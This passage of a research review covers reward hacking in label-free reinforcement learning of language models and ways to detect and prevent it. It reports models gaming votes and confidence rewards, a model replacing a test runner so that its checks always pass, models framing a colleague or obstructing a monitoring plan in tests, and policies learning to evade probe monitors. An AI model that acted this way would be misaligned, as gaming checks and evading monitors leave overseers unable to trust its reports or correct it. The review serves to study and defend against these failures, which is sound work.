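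Several observations fit this explanation. Training collapsed earlier on DAPO than on MATH, which is easier. When Shafayat and colleagues trained only on the easiest third of DAPO, there was no collapse within three passes, whether they chose that third by the untrained model's accuracy or by the size of its majority. The second method needs no answer key. Performance was comparable to training with true answers on the full set. However, the vote score soon settled at around 0.9, so training may have been stable partly because the model had little left to gain.

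Training on a very small set was also stable. When trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model came to repeat the same answer across its attempts at nearly every problem, but it kept its accuracy. With so few problems, the model can reach full agreement by learning a separate answer to each, and then the reward no longer changes the model.

Wilson and colleagues' gradient measurements mainly compared questions on which some samples were right and others wrong, which left out 92 of the 256 questions in the batch on Qwen3-4B-Base. This gap is important because when all samples are wrong, an answer key gives them the same score and provides no training signal, but the vote still rewards the most common error. When the researchers included the omitted questions, the corrected cosine was still 0.985, but R rose from 0.43 to 0.75. The errors on these questions were scattered at the start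 of training, but would no longer be if a template took over. Measuring ρ_e throughout a run that eventually collapses would test the explanation directly.

Batch size probably isn't the main reason for the different outcomes. Shafayat and colleagues used only 16 questions per step, so their updates were noisier than those in the other experiment, which used 256. But random noise averages out over hundreds of steps, and it wouldn't push the model towards the same answer every time.

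### Repairs for vote training

The simplest fix is to stop training early. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems with known answers, and kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on them. Accuracy on the other tests peaked at nearly the same step, so a small labelled set was enough to choose when to stop. With 174 problems, an accuracy of 40% has a standard error of almost four percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a collapse but not a slow decline. Early stopping preserves the gains so far, but the model can't keep improving as it would with true answers.

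Another approach takes the majority vote from answers to a reworded question. In one version of *Co-rewarding*, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, first rephrases each question. The policy answers both wordings, and the majority answer to one serves as the label for the other. This penalises answers that depend on the exact wording. Training was stable on MATH but still collapsed on a 14,000-problem version of DAPO. Zhang and colleagues suggest that MATH problems may be easier to rephrase in varied ways. A more basic problem is that a template answer is the same for both wordings, so it still earns the maximum reward.

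The second version takes the votes from a slowly changing teacher. The teacher's weights start as a copy of the policy's, and each step updates them by

new teacher = α × old teacher + (1 − α) × policy

where α rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 during training. Late in the run, the teacher takes in only 0.01% of the policy per step. If the policy suddenly switched to a template, 100 further steps would move the teacher only about 1% of the way, so its votes would still reward the earlier answers. Training with this teacher remained stable on both datasets, in runs of about 150 steps on MATH and 300 on DAPO, while the ordinary vote collapsed.

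The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Base trained on the DAPO problems, in percent. It includes two confidence-based rewards described below.

| Reward | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 71.2 | 26.2 | 21.1 |
| Ordinary vote | 73.4 | 64.1 | 40.8 |
| Vote on the rephrased question | 73.8 | 75.9 | 43.8 |
| Vote by the slow teacher | 77.8 | 91.9 | 48.5 |
| Self-certainty | 68.4 | 44.8 | 35.4 |
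| Low entropy | 76.6 | 82.8 | 43.4 |
| True answers | 83.6 | 85.1 | 52.9 |

Of the label-free rewards in the table, the slow teacher gave the best results on all three tests. Combining it with rephrased questions did slightly better on MATH-500 (79.2) and the AMC competition problems (49.0), but slightly worse on GSM8K (90.8). Rewards based on true answers still did better than any of these on the two harder tests, MATH-500 and AMC. A model that solves 71% of competition-style problems but only 26% of grade-school ones is probably failing to finish or format its answers, so much of the gain on GSM8K may come from fixing that.

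Updating the teacher more slowly makes a template harder to reach but doesn't remove the incentive to use one. The policy would still earn the maximum reward if both it and the teacher came to give the template. Freezing the votes before training removes this feedback loop, but the votes then can't improve along with the model. Shafayat and colleagues found that freezing them gave stable training with similar accuracy.

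A developer can also reward variety. EVOL-RL, described in *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025), selects answers by majority vote and adds a reward for novelty, which should counteract the narrowing that voting causes. Whether it stops the model from settling on a template depends on what counts as novel. The collapsed model in the DAPO run wrote different random tokens before the same final answer, so a novelty score based on wording alone might reward it. The score would have to depend on whether the reasoning is different and valid, which involves much of the same difficulty as judging the answers.

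Preparing the model before vote training can also help. Rahman and colleagues first trained Llama-3.2-3B on 43,500 maths problems with fully worked solutions, and the model then improved during vote training. It didn't improve when they used the same problems with only the final solutions. Additional pretraining on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text increased the benefit of the worked solutions but couldn't replace them. Plausibly, a better-prepared model's majority answer is right more often, and the model relies less on a default answer. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the model's reasoning supports its answers.

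### Confidence and entropy rewards

Some methods skip the vote and reward confidence directly. Self-certainty, the reward in a method called INTUITOR, compares the model's prediction at each position with a uniform guess over the vocabulary:

self-certainty = average over tokens of KL(U ‖ p)

where U gives every token the same probability and p is the model's prediction for the next token. The value is 0 if the model has no preference and grows as it concentrates its probability on fewer tokens. Entropy rewards work similarly, by paying the model for less uncertain predictions.

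Both rely on confident answers being right more often, which can be true early in training. In earlier results collected by Wilson and colleagues, INTUITOR recovered 76% to 111% of the gain from true answers. But a preference for confidence applies to every question, so its errors cancel less well than a vote's. After a correction for answer length, the cosine between INTUITOR's update and the true-answer update was 0.94 to 0.97 on the Qwen models, but only 0.76 and 0.79 on the two Llama models.

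The shortcut is also easy to reach, because a model that repeats itself can predict the next word almost perfectly. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model rewarded for low entropy repeated text until it reached the length limit. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, training with self-certainty as the reward collapsed in every setting. Even Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which remained stable on mathematics under majority voting, collapsed after about 200 steps. Majority voting stops updating the model once all its answers agree, but self-certainty has no upper limit, so a model can always score higher by becoming more certain.

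## What does a trained model carry over from its grader's mistakes?

A grader scores a model only on its training questions, so the lasting damage from the grader's mistakes depends on how the model answers new questions. Wilson and colleagues found that errors specific to single questions largely cancel within an update, while errors that follow a common rule add up. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance found a similar division in finished models.

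The study used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in 814 runs. The models answered short factual questions or said "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering had the higher expected reward only if the grader would accept the answer more than half the time. Runs typically used 750 questions for training and about 750 others for testing.

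The graders included an answer key, five judges with 8 to 13 billion parameters that did not see a reference answer, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger model. One of the smaller judges also graded with the correct answer in its prompt. In other runs, the researchers inserted the grader's errors by hand.

Each small judge gave a probability that an answer was correct, and the researchers chose the threshold for acceptance. At a threshold of 0.5, the Qwen3.5-9B judge accepted 70–80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong, and the models learned to answer nearly everything. The researchers therefore also tested stricter thresholds, the strictest of which made a judge accept only 35% of answers. For three of the judges, this threshold was at least 0.97, so they rejected many answers they rated as probably correct.

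### Wrong answers stayed with their questions

Models trained by lenient judges learned wrong answers, but mostly ones specific to the training questions. On those questions, a judge was 34 percentage points more likely than other judges to accept wrong answers from the model it had trained. On new questions, the difference was 3 points, so about 9% of the effect carried over.

Yue and Vance also built a grader whose errors had no pattern. It accepted a fixed 35% of wrong answers, chosen by a hash, a calculation that turns a question and answer into an arbitrary but repeatable number. After the model was trained, the grader accepted 83–85% of its wrong answers to training questions, so the model had memorised many wrong answers that the grader would accept. On new questions, the grader accepted 35–36% of the model's wrong answers, the same as chance.

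Memorisation depended on repeating the training questions. The share of wrong answers that the judge accepted rose by 12 percentage points when the questions were first repeated, while 100 extra steps without more repeats added at most 3 points.

Training with a lenient judge still led to more wrong answers on new questions, because the model never learned to abstain. Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions after training with the Qwen3.5-9B judge at the 0.5 threshold, compared with 11 after training with the answer key.

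A grader's correct knowledge hardly carried over either. In principle, a grader that knows the answers could teach a model which of its own answers to trust. To test this, the researchers compared each trained model with the untrained model, which sampled 32 answers to each question and abstained on the questions where the fewest answers agreed, as often as the trained model abstained. On a 100-point scale, models trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this baseline on average. Models trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 points above it, and those trained with the judge that saw the correct answer scored 1.0 above, both within the margin of error.

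Models trained with these three graders corrected some of their answers to new questions, but so did models trained on their own votes, which contain no outside knowledge. Beyond the votes' effect, the graders added only 0.4 to 1.2 right answers per 100 questions. A reward can only select among answers the model already gives, and learning the right answer to one trivia question rarely helps with another.

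### Twelve verdicts about former states

Rejections spread much further when they were concentrated on one kind of question. The training questions from PopQA, a dataset of factual questions, included 17 about the capitals of former states. Llama answered 12 of these correctly, but the Qwen3.5-9B judge at its strictest setting rejected 11 of the 12. For example, it rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer a 96% chance of being right, below its threshold of 98%.

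Yue and Vance then asked Llama for the capitals of 270 former states and 65 present-day ones, none of which had appeared in training. Before training, Llama knew 187 of the former-state capitals and all 65 present-day ones. Afterwards, it refused to give 98% of the former-state capitals it had known and 1% of the present-day ones. It said "I don't know" for the Roman Empire and Yugoslavia but still gave Astana for Kazakhstan.

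Strictness alone explains part of this loss. When the researchers graded with the answer key but rejected right answers at random, so that Llama abstained about equally often, it refused to answer 50% of the questions about former-state capitals.

To isolate the effect of the twelve verdicts, they copied the rejections of another judge, Mistral-Nemo-12B, onto the training questions. They then set the verdicts on the twelve answers by hand and changed nothing else.

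| Former-state training answers rejected | Capitals Llama refuses | Capitals Qwen refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 12 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 of 12 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 of 12 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 of 12 | 97% | 76% |

The payoffs may explain why four rejections had such a large effect. Llama got the other five of the 17 questions wrong. If the grader also rejects those five, rejecting four of the twelve right answers leaves 8 of 17 accepted, or 47%, just below the 50% at which answering becomes worthwhile. With none of the twelve rejected, the share is 71%. Yue and Vance don't make this calculation, and it can't explain why Llama still refused 31% when none of the twelve were rejected.

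The contrast was larger with a more lenient grader, which accepted as many answers as the answer key did. Llama refused 5% of the questions about unseen capitals of former states when this grader accepted all twelve training answers, and 90% when it rejected them. Each figure is an average of three runs, and the results of the two sets of runs didn't overlap.

Llama also became more extreme than its judges. At its strictest setting, the OLMo judge accepted 16% of Llama's right answers about former states and 54% of those about present-day ones. After training, Llama refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of questions about present-day ones. The same reward rule would produce this, since answering earns more reward on average than refusing when the judge accepts 54% of right answers, but not when it accepts 16%.

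Rejecting other kinds of question didn't have this effect. With graders that rejected whole kinds of question but no capitals, the models abstained on about 70% of new questions but on at most 2% of the questions about former-state capitals.

### Why accuracy and abstention rates hid the loss

Former-state capitals made up only 2.3% of the training questions, so refusing all of them hardly changes a model's overall abstention rate. In the experiment with the lenient grader, models that refused 90% of these capitals abstained on 6% of all new questions, while models that refused 5% abstained on 8%. They scored 71.4 and 74.1 respectively by the answer key. A developer would notice this difference only with a second run for comparison.

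Strict judges changed which questions the models refused without increasing how many they refused. Across the three datasets, models trained with strict judges refused 25.5 questions they had known the answers to per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for models trained with random rejections at the same abstention rate.

A developer could have this problem even with a sensible threshold. When the threshold was set so that the Qwen3.5-9B judge accepted as many answers as the answer key did, Llama earned nearly the same true reward as at the 0.5 threshold (81 compared with 82) and gave a third as many wrong answers. But it refused an average of 42% of the former-state capitals (10% to 68% over five runs). With two of the other judges, whose thresholds were set the same way, it refused only 3% and 7%, so these refusals aren't inevitable.

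A majority vote of five judges did no better at the strictest setting, because the judges share many errors. The panel rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers, and the trained models refused 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the capitals. The panel was better than its members at telling right answers from wrong ones. With a looser threshold, it would have rejected only two to four of the twelve, but no model was trained with that threshold.

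After training with strict judges, the models could still name most of the capitals they refused to give. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know" as the model wrote its answer, Llama gave the right capital in 95% of the cases it had refused, and Qwen did so in 90%. Most of these answers were the same as before training.

This result depends partly on the KL penalty. In two Llama runs with a lenient judge and no penalty, accuracy on new questions fell from 75% to 39% even with refusals blocked. Models that ended up refusing every question also lost knowledge. In four Qwen runs where this happened, the models got 4% of new questions right when forced to answer, compared with 26% before training.

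Llama also began refusing a second category of questions in the same way, those of the form "In what country is X?" It refused 83% of new questions that it had reliably answered correctly before training with strict judges, compared with 42% after equally strict random rejections and 3% after training with the answer key. At the more lenient setting, judges caused no extra refusals in this category.

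Both categories come from one dataset of short questions. The researchers also looked for a similar pattern in judges' verdicts on open-ended requests, but the rejections didn't concentrate in any category, so there was no pattern to test.

### Votes fixed before training

Because so little of a grader's knowledge carried over, Yue and Vance tried a grader with no knowledge, the vote described earlier among 32 of the untrained model's answers. If at least 20 answers agreed, the answer they shared became the key. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned credit.

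Across six combinations of model and dataset, true reward was 0.2 points lower with this vote than with the answer key, with a 95% interval from 1.1 points lower to 0.7 higher. The trained models also still answered most questions about the capitals of former states, refusing only 9% (Qwen) and 11% (Llama).

As with the frozen votes in the previous section, a template can't gain votes as it spreads. A small group of matching answers can't win either, because an answer needs 20 of 32 samples. None of the 18 runs ended with the model refusing everything. When the answer key was the grader, four of six Qwen runs ended that way on one dataset, where the key rejected over a third of right answers because their wording didn't match.

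The vote did clearly worse in one of the six combinations, Qwen on TriviaQA, where it scored 3.4 points below the key. Qwen was overconfident on this dataset. When 20 to 25 of its samples agreed, the shared answer was right only 47% of the time, so the vote rewarded answers that should have been abstentions. Requiring 27 matching samples restored the key's reward. A developer needs some labelled questions to find the right threshold, and 100 may be too few. In random draws of 100 from this dataset, the estimated threshold mostly fell between 15 and 31.

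The answer key is also an easy standard to match on the trivia questions, because training with it taught the models little beyond when to abstain. In the mathematics experiments described earlier, training with true answers often gave clearly better results than voting. Better graders still helped somewhat on the trivia questions. On average, grading by Sonnet led to scores 2.0 points higher than voting did, and grading by the judge that saw the correct answer led to scores 3.1 points higher.

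### The form of an answer spreads

A model can learn the form of answer that its grader rewards and use it on any question. In one set of runs, the grader accepted right answers and 80% of wrong answers that had at least five words. In all eight runs, the models gave longer answers to new questions.

The table compares several kinds of grading error by how much of their effect on training questions also appeared on new ones.

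| Grading error | Share of effect that carried over |
|---|---|
| Accepting wrong answers chosen by a hash | 1% |
| Accepting wrong answers that other judges reject | 9% |
| A strict judge's rejections of right answers | 17–27% |
| Accepting long wrong answers | 67% |
| Rejecting right answers on chosen kinds of question | 77–87% |

The effect of a grader's mistakes carries over to the trained model when the model can recognise the pattern in them from the question or from its own answer. A strict judge's rejections carry over partly, presumably because some depend on the type of question and others are specific to a single question.

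A preference for one form of answer can help a model answer correctly, or it can give the model a shortcut. After training with the OLMo judge, Llama answered questions from the NQ-open dataset in full sentences and got about a third of its previously wrong answers right. In one run without a KL penalty, a smaller Granite model answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, which its judge accepted.

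This helps explain why Yue and Vance's results differ from those of Zhou's self-play experiment, in which the judge accepted more wrong answers even on problems outside the training set. Zhou's policy wrote a reasoning trace with each answer, so it could learn a convincing style that worked on any problem. Yue and Vance limited answers to 32 tokens, which left their policy much less room to persuade the grader.

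### Does exploiting a grader change behaviour elsewhere?

A model that learns to exploit its grader might also start to misbehave in unrelated situations. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broad misconduct that results from training on a narrow task. In 2025, a team at Anthropic reported it in models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Four projects in 2026 looked for the same effect in models with public weights, with mixed results. All four graded models with flawed code tests, so they don't measure the effect of self-grading.

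In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute trained four models with 7 to 120 billion parameters on programming problems with three loopholes. The models learned of the loopholes from the prompt, from synthetic documents (machine-written texts that resemble ordinary training data) or from both. Most of the misconduct appeared in two tests. In one, a trading assistant can frame a colleague to expand its own role. In the other, the model can obstruct a plan to monitor it.

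The highest overall rate of misconduct came from a run of Olmo-7B that had both the documents and the prompt. It framed the colleague in 71% of trials but misbehaved in less than 11% of trials on each of the other tests. The largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, changed little when the prompt described the loopholes, and it never learned to use them from the documents alone. These rates are based on a language model's judgments. Golechha and colleagues had replaced the original judges because those judges sometimes marked gibberish or confusion as misaligned.

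Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained it on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, using a prompt that described ways around the tests. Misconduct increased only in runs where the model learned to hack. When the prompt also said hacking was acceptable in this setting, the model still hacked, but its misconduct stayed close to that of models that had never learned to hack.

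Conveying the same message through synthetic documents before training made misalignment worse. The model endorsed the message in conversation and under challenge, but after it learned to hack, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. A model's statements about hacking therefore don't reliably predict what it will carry over from learning to hack. The benefit of permissive prompts isn't settled either, since Golechha and colleagues saw no clear benefit from them in Olmo-7B.

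Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found almost no wider misconduct. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on more varied coding tasks without telling them about the loopholes. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating, and it learned, among other tricks, to replace the test runner with a program that always reported success. Both models also cheated more on some unfamiliar tasks, including a chess game, but often stopped after one attempt. They scored near zero on the misconduct tests from Anthropic's study, apart from one test that Kimi sometimes failed even before training. Training with a prompt that called hacking evil made no difference.

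These models can become broadly misaligned, as both did after supervised training on examples of insecure code. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that theirs learned a set of tricks rather than a general disposition. They also suspect that documents about reward hacking lead a model to treat the behavior as a single trait of a malicious character. That might explain some of the Olmo results, but the projects also differ in their models, tasks and tests.

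Training a model's character beforehand offered partial protection. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught gpt-oss-20b a written set of rules, including one against gaming evaluations, then trained it on some of Yudelson and Ivanov's tasks. The model still learned to hack code tests, but on text tasks with an obvious scoring flaw, such as a thank-you note scored by counting words like "grateful", it hacked about half as often as the original model did after the same training. Harmful actions in simulated workplace scenarios became slightly more common, but extreme misalignment stayed near zero. The study used only one small model and trained it once on each version of the rules.

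Self-grading might affect a model's wider behaviour less than flawed code tests do if the exploit is an ordinary mistake. A model that writes plausible but wrong sums may not associate this with cheating, and in Jose and Stastny's experiment, removing that association prevented most of the spread to other behaviour. Inventing a content policy to satisfy a judge, as one model described earlier did, is closer to deliberate deception and could spread more. None of the four projects tested either case.

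## How can the exploitation be detected and prevented?

A developer can detect reward hacking by comparing the score with a trusted check that is not used in the reward. The check can be small, since a rise in acceptance from 72% to 94%, like the one in Zhou's self-play, is about five standard errors on 128 questions with known answers. A slow decline, like the one on the 174 problems held out from vote training, is harder to detect.

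The check also becomes less reliable if the developer keeps using it to make choices. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good, and each accuracy measurement has an independent standard error of 2.8 points, as it would with 200 questions and accuracy near 20%. The highest-scoring checkpoint will then seem about five points more accurate than it is. The developer can avoid this by keeping a second labelled set for the final measurement.

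It's safer to compare the grader's score with the true check for each answer as well as on average. If half the answers are right and the grader accepts 70% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, both acceptance and accuracy are 50%. The judge-truth gap is then zero, even though 15% of all answers are wrong and accepted. Khalifa and colleagues computed the true reward for every answer in their number-puzzle environment, kept it out of training, and counted a hack whenever an answer passed the tests but failed the true check.

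A rise in the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers the grader accepts, is the most direct sign that a policy is exploiting its grader. If the grader changes along with the policy, however, the rate may rise because the grader has become more lenient. A developer can rule this out by keeping a copy of the original grader and having it grade the later answers. Zhou did this and found that the original grader's false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89% for the 4-billion-parameter model, from 60% to 89% for the 14-billion one, and from 44% to 93% for the 8-billion one, which had the lowest rate at the start and the highest at the end.

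Zhou also proposes a risk score that a developer can compute before training. It is the false-positive rate multiplied by the policy's error rate, which gives the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted. According to the paper, the score ranks settings by how badly self-play will inflate the grade. But among the four Qwen3 sizes, the 8-billion-parameter model has the lowest risk score (0.30) and the second-largest final gap (0.62). The score may separate very safe settings from very exposed ones, but it can't replace measurements during training.

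A control run with true rewards shows whether the judge's reward is causing the problem. If accuracy stays flat under both rewards, the policy may have had little left to learn. If acceptance is inflated only in the run with the judge's reward, that reward caused the inflation. The control run needs labels for the training questions, so a developer without them would have to use a similar task with an answer key. Each reward needs several runs, since two of the five Gemma runs described earlier showed no inflation.

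Trusted checks can also remove cheating from the worked examples used before reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues followed common practice and kept only examples that passed the tests, but cheating can pass the tests too, which is how the 1.2% of cheating examples described earlier got through. In a further experiment with 2,000 examples, a lower share of cheating examples reduced later hacking in some models but only delayed it in others. Qwen2.5-3B's hacking rate levelled off at about 19% when 5% of its examples contained cheating, and at around 50% with higher shares. Llama-3.2-3B's hacking rate reached about 80% with all three shares tested.

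### Commit-first judging

An ordinary reference-free judge decides whether an answer seems right. A commit-first judge can have the answer in view, but it must write its own before using the one it is judging, and it accepts only if the two match.

Zhou compared commit-first judging with a prompt that told the judge to solve the problem itself and to reject the answer when uncertain. With that prompt, Qwen3-4B still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers that self-play had produced. With commit-first judging, it accepted 1.2%, and the answer it committed to was correct 97% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B improved almost as much. Its discrimination rose from 0.08 to 0.91, and it accepted 3.5% of wrong answers.

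A stricter version, blind solving, hides the policy's answer until the judge has written its own. On the full test set, the blind-solving Qwen judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones, both before and after the policy's self-play.

Zhou concludes that seeing an answer anchors the judge, so it scores how plausible the answer looks even though it could have solved the problem itself. This is probably right, but how much the judge can reason may matter too. The ordinary judge had at most 256 tokens and gave its score first, while the blind solver in the Gemma experiment could reason for up to 2,048 tokens. Giving the ordinary judge the same budget would make the comparison fairer.

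Blind solving also worked as a training reward. When its verdicts replaced the ordinary judge's in the same self-play loop, the reward accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs, which puts the 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate at 1%. With Gemma-3-12B as the policy and Qwen3-4B as the blind solver, three runs produced only one false positive among the audited answers, on an ambiguous question.

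Blind solving kept the grade reliable, but the policy did not become more accurate in either case. This isn't surprising, because even grading with the answer key had added only three points in the same loop.

### Why an independent solver resists persuasion

The judge's own error rate limits how many wrong answers it can accept. Let s be the judge's accuracy on the questions that the policy gets wrong. If the policy's answer is wrong and the judge's own answer matches it, the judge must be wrong too. Therefore

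false-positive rate = P(judge gives the same wrong answer | policy is wrong) ≤ P(judge is wrong | policy is wrong) = 1 − s

This step holds for any judge that accepts only matches, even one that copies whatever it sees, because copying would make s zero. Independence lets a developer measure s by having the judge solve the questions without seeing the policy's answers, so the policy can't lower s by writing more persuasively.

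Zhou uses the judge's overall accuracy of 93%, which gives a limit of 7%. Strictly, s covers only the questions the policy gets wrong, about 80% of the total. If all the judge's errors fell on those questions, the limit would be 0.07/0.8, or almost 9%. The measured rate was much lower because the judge has to make the same mistake as the policy, and there are many ways to get a word problem wrong.

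The limit can also reveal a judge that isn't working independently. The judge that was told to solve the problem itself accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, about 65 percentage points more than an independent solver of the same ability could have. It was either copying the policy's answers or not solving the problems at all.

Commit-first judging makes things worse if the judge can't do the task. Zhou applied it to the programming experiment described earlier, in which a judge chooses among 16 programs for each problem. The judge first committed to a sketch of an algorithm or, in a second version, a complete program. The table shows the judge-truth gap after selection.

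| Qwen3 judge | Ordinary judging | Commits to a sketch | Commits to a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 0.588 | 0.637 | 0.664 |
| 4 billion | – | 0.308 | – |
| 8 billion | 0.378 | 0.227 | 0.231 |
| 14 billion | – | 0.225 | 0.197 |

The smallest judge's own solutions were mostly wrong, so comparing programs against them made its choices worse. The larger judges still overestimated the selected programs by about 20 points or more. Two correct programs can look completely different, so the judge can't accept only exact matches, and the limit of 1 − s no longer applies. The same is true of essays, advice and most other open-ended work. Zhou suggests that judges could commit to a rubric or a set of tests instead, but leaves this for future work.

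### When judge and policy are equally able

The experiments gave the judge a large advantage over the policy. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems when it could reason first, but only about 20% in the policy's answer format. A blind solver never sees the policy's answers, so the developer could have had it solve every training question once and stored the results. The reward was in effect an answer key that was 93% correct, written by a much more capable version of the policy.

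A model that trains itself on problems at the limit of its ability has no such version available. Suppose the judge and policy are the same model, allowed the same amount of reasoning, and the model always solves 60% of the questions and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the others. The judge then accepts every answer. Its overall accuracy is 60%, but s is zero because it fails on exactly the questions where the policy fails. The limit on the false-positive rate is therefore 100%.

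Real models vary between attempts. If the judge's answer is simply another sample from the policy, an answer that the policy gives with probability p earns p on average. The policy's average score on a question is then

p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

summed over all the answers it might give. The score is highest, at 1, when the policy always gives the same answer, whether or not it is correct. In the earlier example with 16 samples, the shared wrong answer would earn 0.56 on average and the right answer 0.31.

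If an equally able judge shares the policy's errors, blind solving comes close to rewarding the policy for agreeing with itself, which has the same problems as majority voting. This is an inference from the definitions. Zhou didn't test such a pairing, but the paper warns that strongly correlated errors would loosen the limit. Freezing the judge should at least keep it from drifting together with the policy, as freezing the votes did. Blind solving would still be better than an ordinary self-judge because it wouldn't reward persuasive writing.

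### Penalties, screening and inoculation prompting

Another approach keeps the flawed reward and tries to stop the model from exploiting it. The most detailed comparison uses the coding environment described earlier, in which Qwen3-4B can replace the function that tests its program. A monitor checks each answer for signs of hacking. The developer can then subtract a penalty from the reward of flagged answers or exclude them from the update.

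Some monitors used the true labels, with or without random errors added. Others were language-model judges, or probes, which are small classifiers that take the policy's internal activations as input. Inoculation prompting needs no monitor. It adds an instruction that encourages hacking during training and removes it afterwards. The hope is that the model will associate hacking with the instruction and behave normally without it.

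The environment's designers first tried each method in three runs of 200 steps.

| Method | Hacking after training | Coding performance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | – |
| Penalty, perfect monitor | about 0% | better than training without the loophole |
| Screening, perfect monitor | 0.9% | better than training without the loophole |
| Penalty, monitor with 10% random errors | 15% on average, from one hacked run | worse than with a perfect monitor |
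| Penalty, probe | 0% | better than with the judge |
| Screening, probe | one of three runs hacked | better than with the judge |
| Penalty, judge | no run above 20% | clearly reduced |
| Screening, judge | two of three runs hacked | clearly reduced |
| Inoculation prompting | from low to almost complete | fell most with the most protective prompt |

Screening left coding performance about 2.3 points higher than penalties did at the same monitor accuracy, but penalties prevented more hacking. An imperfect monitor sometimes flags legitimate programs, and penalizing them discourages good code, whereas screening only discards them. But if screening removes most of a batch, the few hacks the monitor misses make up much of what remains.

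Even perfect screening isn't completely safe, because it gives the model no reason to avoid hacking, and related behaviour, such as replacing the tests around a correct program, can still spread. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), a larger follow-up, found that policies screened by a probe still learned to hack by exploiting errors the probe had made from the start.

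Simple arithmetic shows how large a penalty has to be when, as described earlier, code in the right form earns 0.5 and passing the tests 3 more. Let c be the penalty, ρ the share of hacks that the monitor flags, φ the share of honest answers that it flags, and a the share of honest attempts that succeed. A hack earns 3.5 − ρc on average and an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 3a − φc, so honesty pays when

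c > 3(1 − a) / (ρ − φ)

The denominator measures how well the monitor distinguishes hacking from honest attempts. If ρ is 90%, φ is 10% and the model solves 20% of the problems, the penalty must exceed 3, which is the penalty the designers used. On a problem the model can't solve, it must exceed 3.75. This shortfall may explain why the model learned to hack in one of the three runs with such a monitor.

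The formula treats ρ as fixed, but a policy can learn to write hacks that the monitor misses. Wong and colleagues ran each condition ten times for 400 steps and found that the policy learned to hack in most runs despite a penalty from a probe or from Qwen3 235B, a judge almost 60 times its size. Monitors with random errors did at least as well, though they were no more accurate, because random errors have no pattern for the policy to learn.

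This seems to contradict the probe's success in the first set of runs. The results probably differ because the first probe learned from hacks in the same environment, while the later ones learned from other datasets. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on hacks from three of their own runs, it again suppressed hacking. In new runs, however, the policy's activations shifted in a way that lowered the probe's scores, so a low hacking rate doesn't prove that the probe still works.

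A monitor's accuracy before training predicted its usefulness poorly. Four judges did about equally well on a fixed set of answers, but the policy's final coding performance was 19.4% when GLM 5.1 was the judge and 12.7% when Qwen3 235B was. In three runs, the Qwen judge's accuracy fell by 43 points. Accuracy also fell by 30 to 34 points for three judges not used in training. Persuasive answers to word problems similarly transferred between judges.

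Light or infrequent penalties failed to stop hacking, but penalties can also be too strong. When Wong and colleagues made the penalty proportional to the monitor's score and doubled its weight, 40% of the runs ended up writing only incorrect programs, because lowering the monitor's score had become more important than solving the problem.

Training on easier problems reduced hacking even without a monitor. All unmonitored runs learned to hack on the standard problems, 20% of which the untrained model could solve. On an easier set, 49% of which it could solve, only 60% of runs learned to hack, and they began about 70 steps later on average. This fits GRPO's tendency, described earlier, to reinforce a shortcut most strongly where honest answers fail.

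Wong and colleagues then combined several of these improvements (a more sensitive monitor, easier problems and a stronger judge) in two other environments. In one, a medical chat, the policy could earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. The combination lowered the hacking rate by 23 points compared with no monitor, without reducing performance. In the other, the policy wrote biographies and earned more reward by inventing facts. The basic judge had no effect there, while the improved version lowered the hacking rate by 86 points. Similar improvements to a probe lowered it by only 9 points.

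These methods are harder to apply to self-grading. A monitor can spot a replaced test function in the code without solving the problem. When a self-judge accepts a wrong sum, there is no similar sign of cheating, so the monitor would have to work out the answer itself, and a monitor that can do that could supply the reward directly.

### Likelihood under a separate model

Some researchers avoid verdicts altogether and reward a model for writing text that another model finds likely. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, use a frozen model from a different family as the "verifier". In the simpler of their two versions, the reward for an answer of T tokens is

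reward = (1/T) × Σ log P(token | question and earlier tokens)

where P is the verifier's prediction. They claim that the policy can't game this signal through self-consistency. In a narrow sense this is true, because giving the same answer more often doesn't make that answer more likely under the verifier.

But the policy can still raise the reward without improving its answers, because the reward measures how predictable the text is. Repetition is an obvious risk, as it was with the confidence rewards described earlier. In the paper's illustration, a thoughtful answer has an average surprise (the negative of the reward) of 0.6, and an empty one has 3.4. Suppose a policy writes 20 tokens of the empty answer and then repeats them nine times. If we assume the verifier's surprise at each repeated token is only 0.05, the average falls to about 0.39, so the repeated empty answer scores better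 than the thoughtful one.

The mathematics in the paper points the same way. The expected total log-likelihood equals

−KL(policy ‖ verifier) − H(policy)

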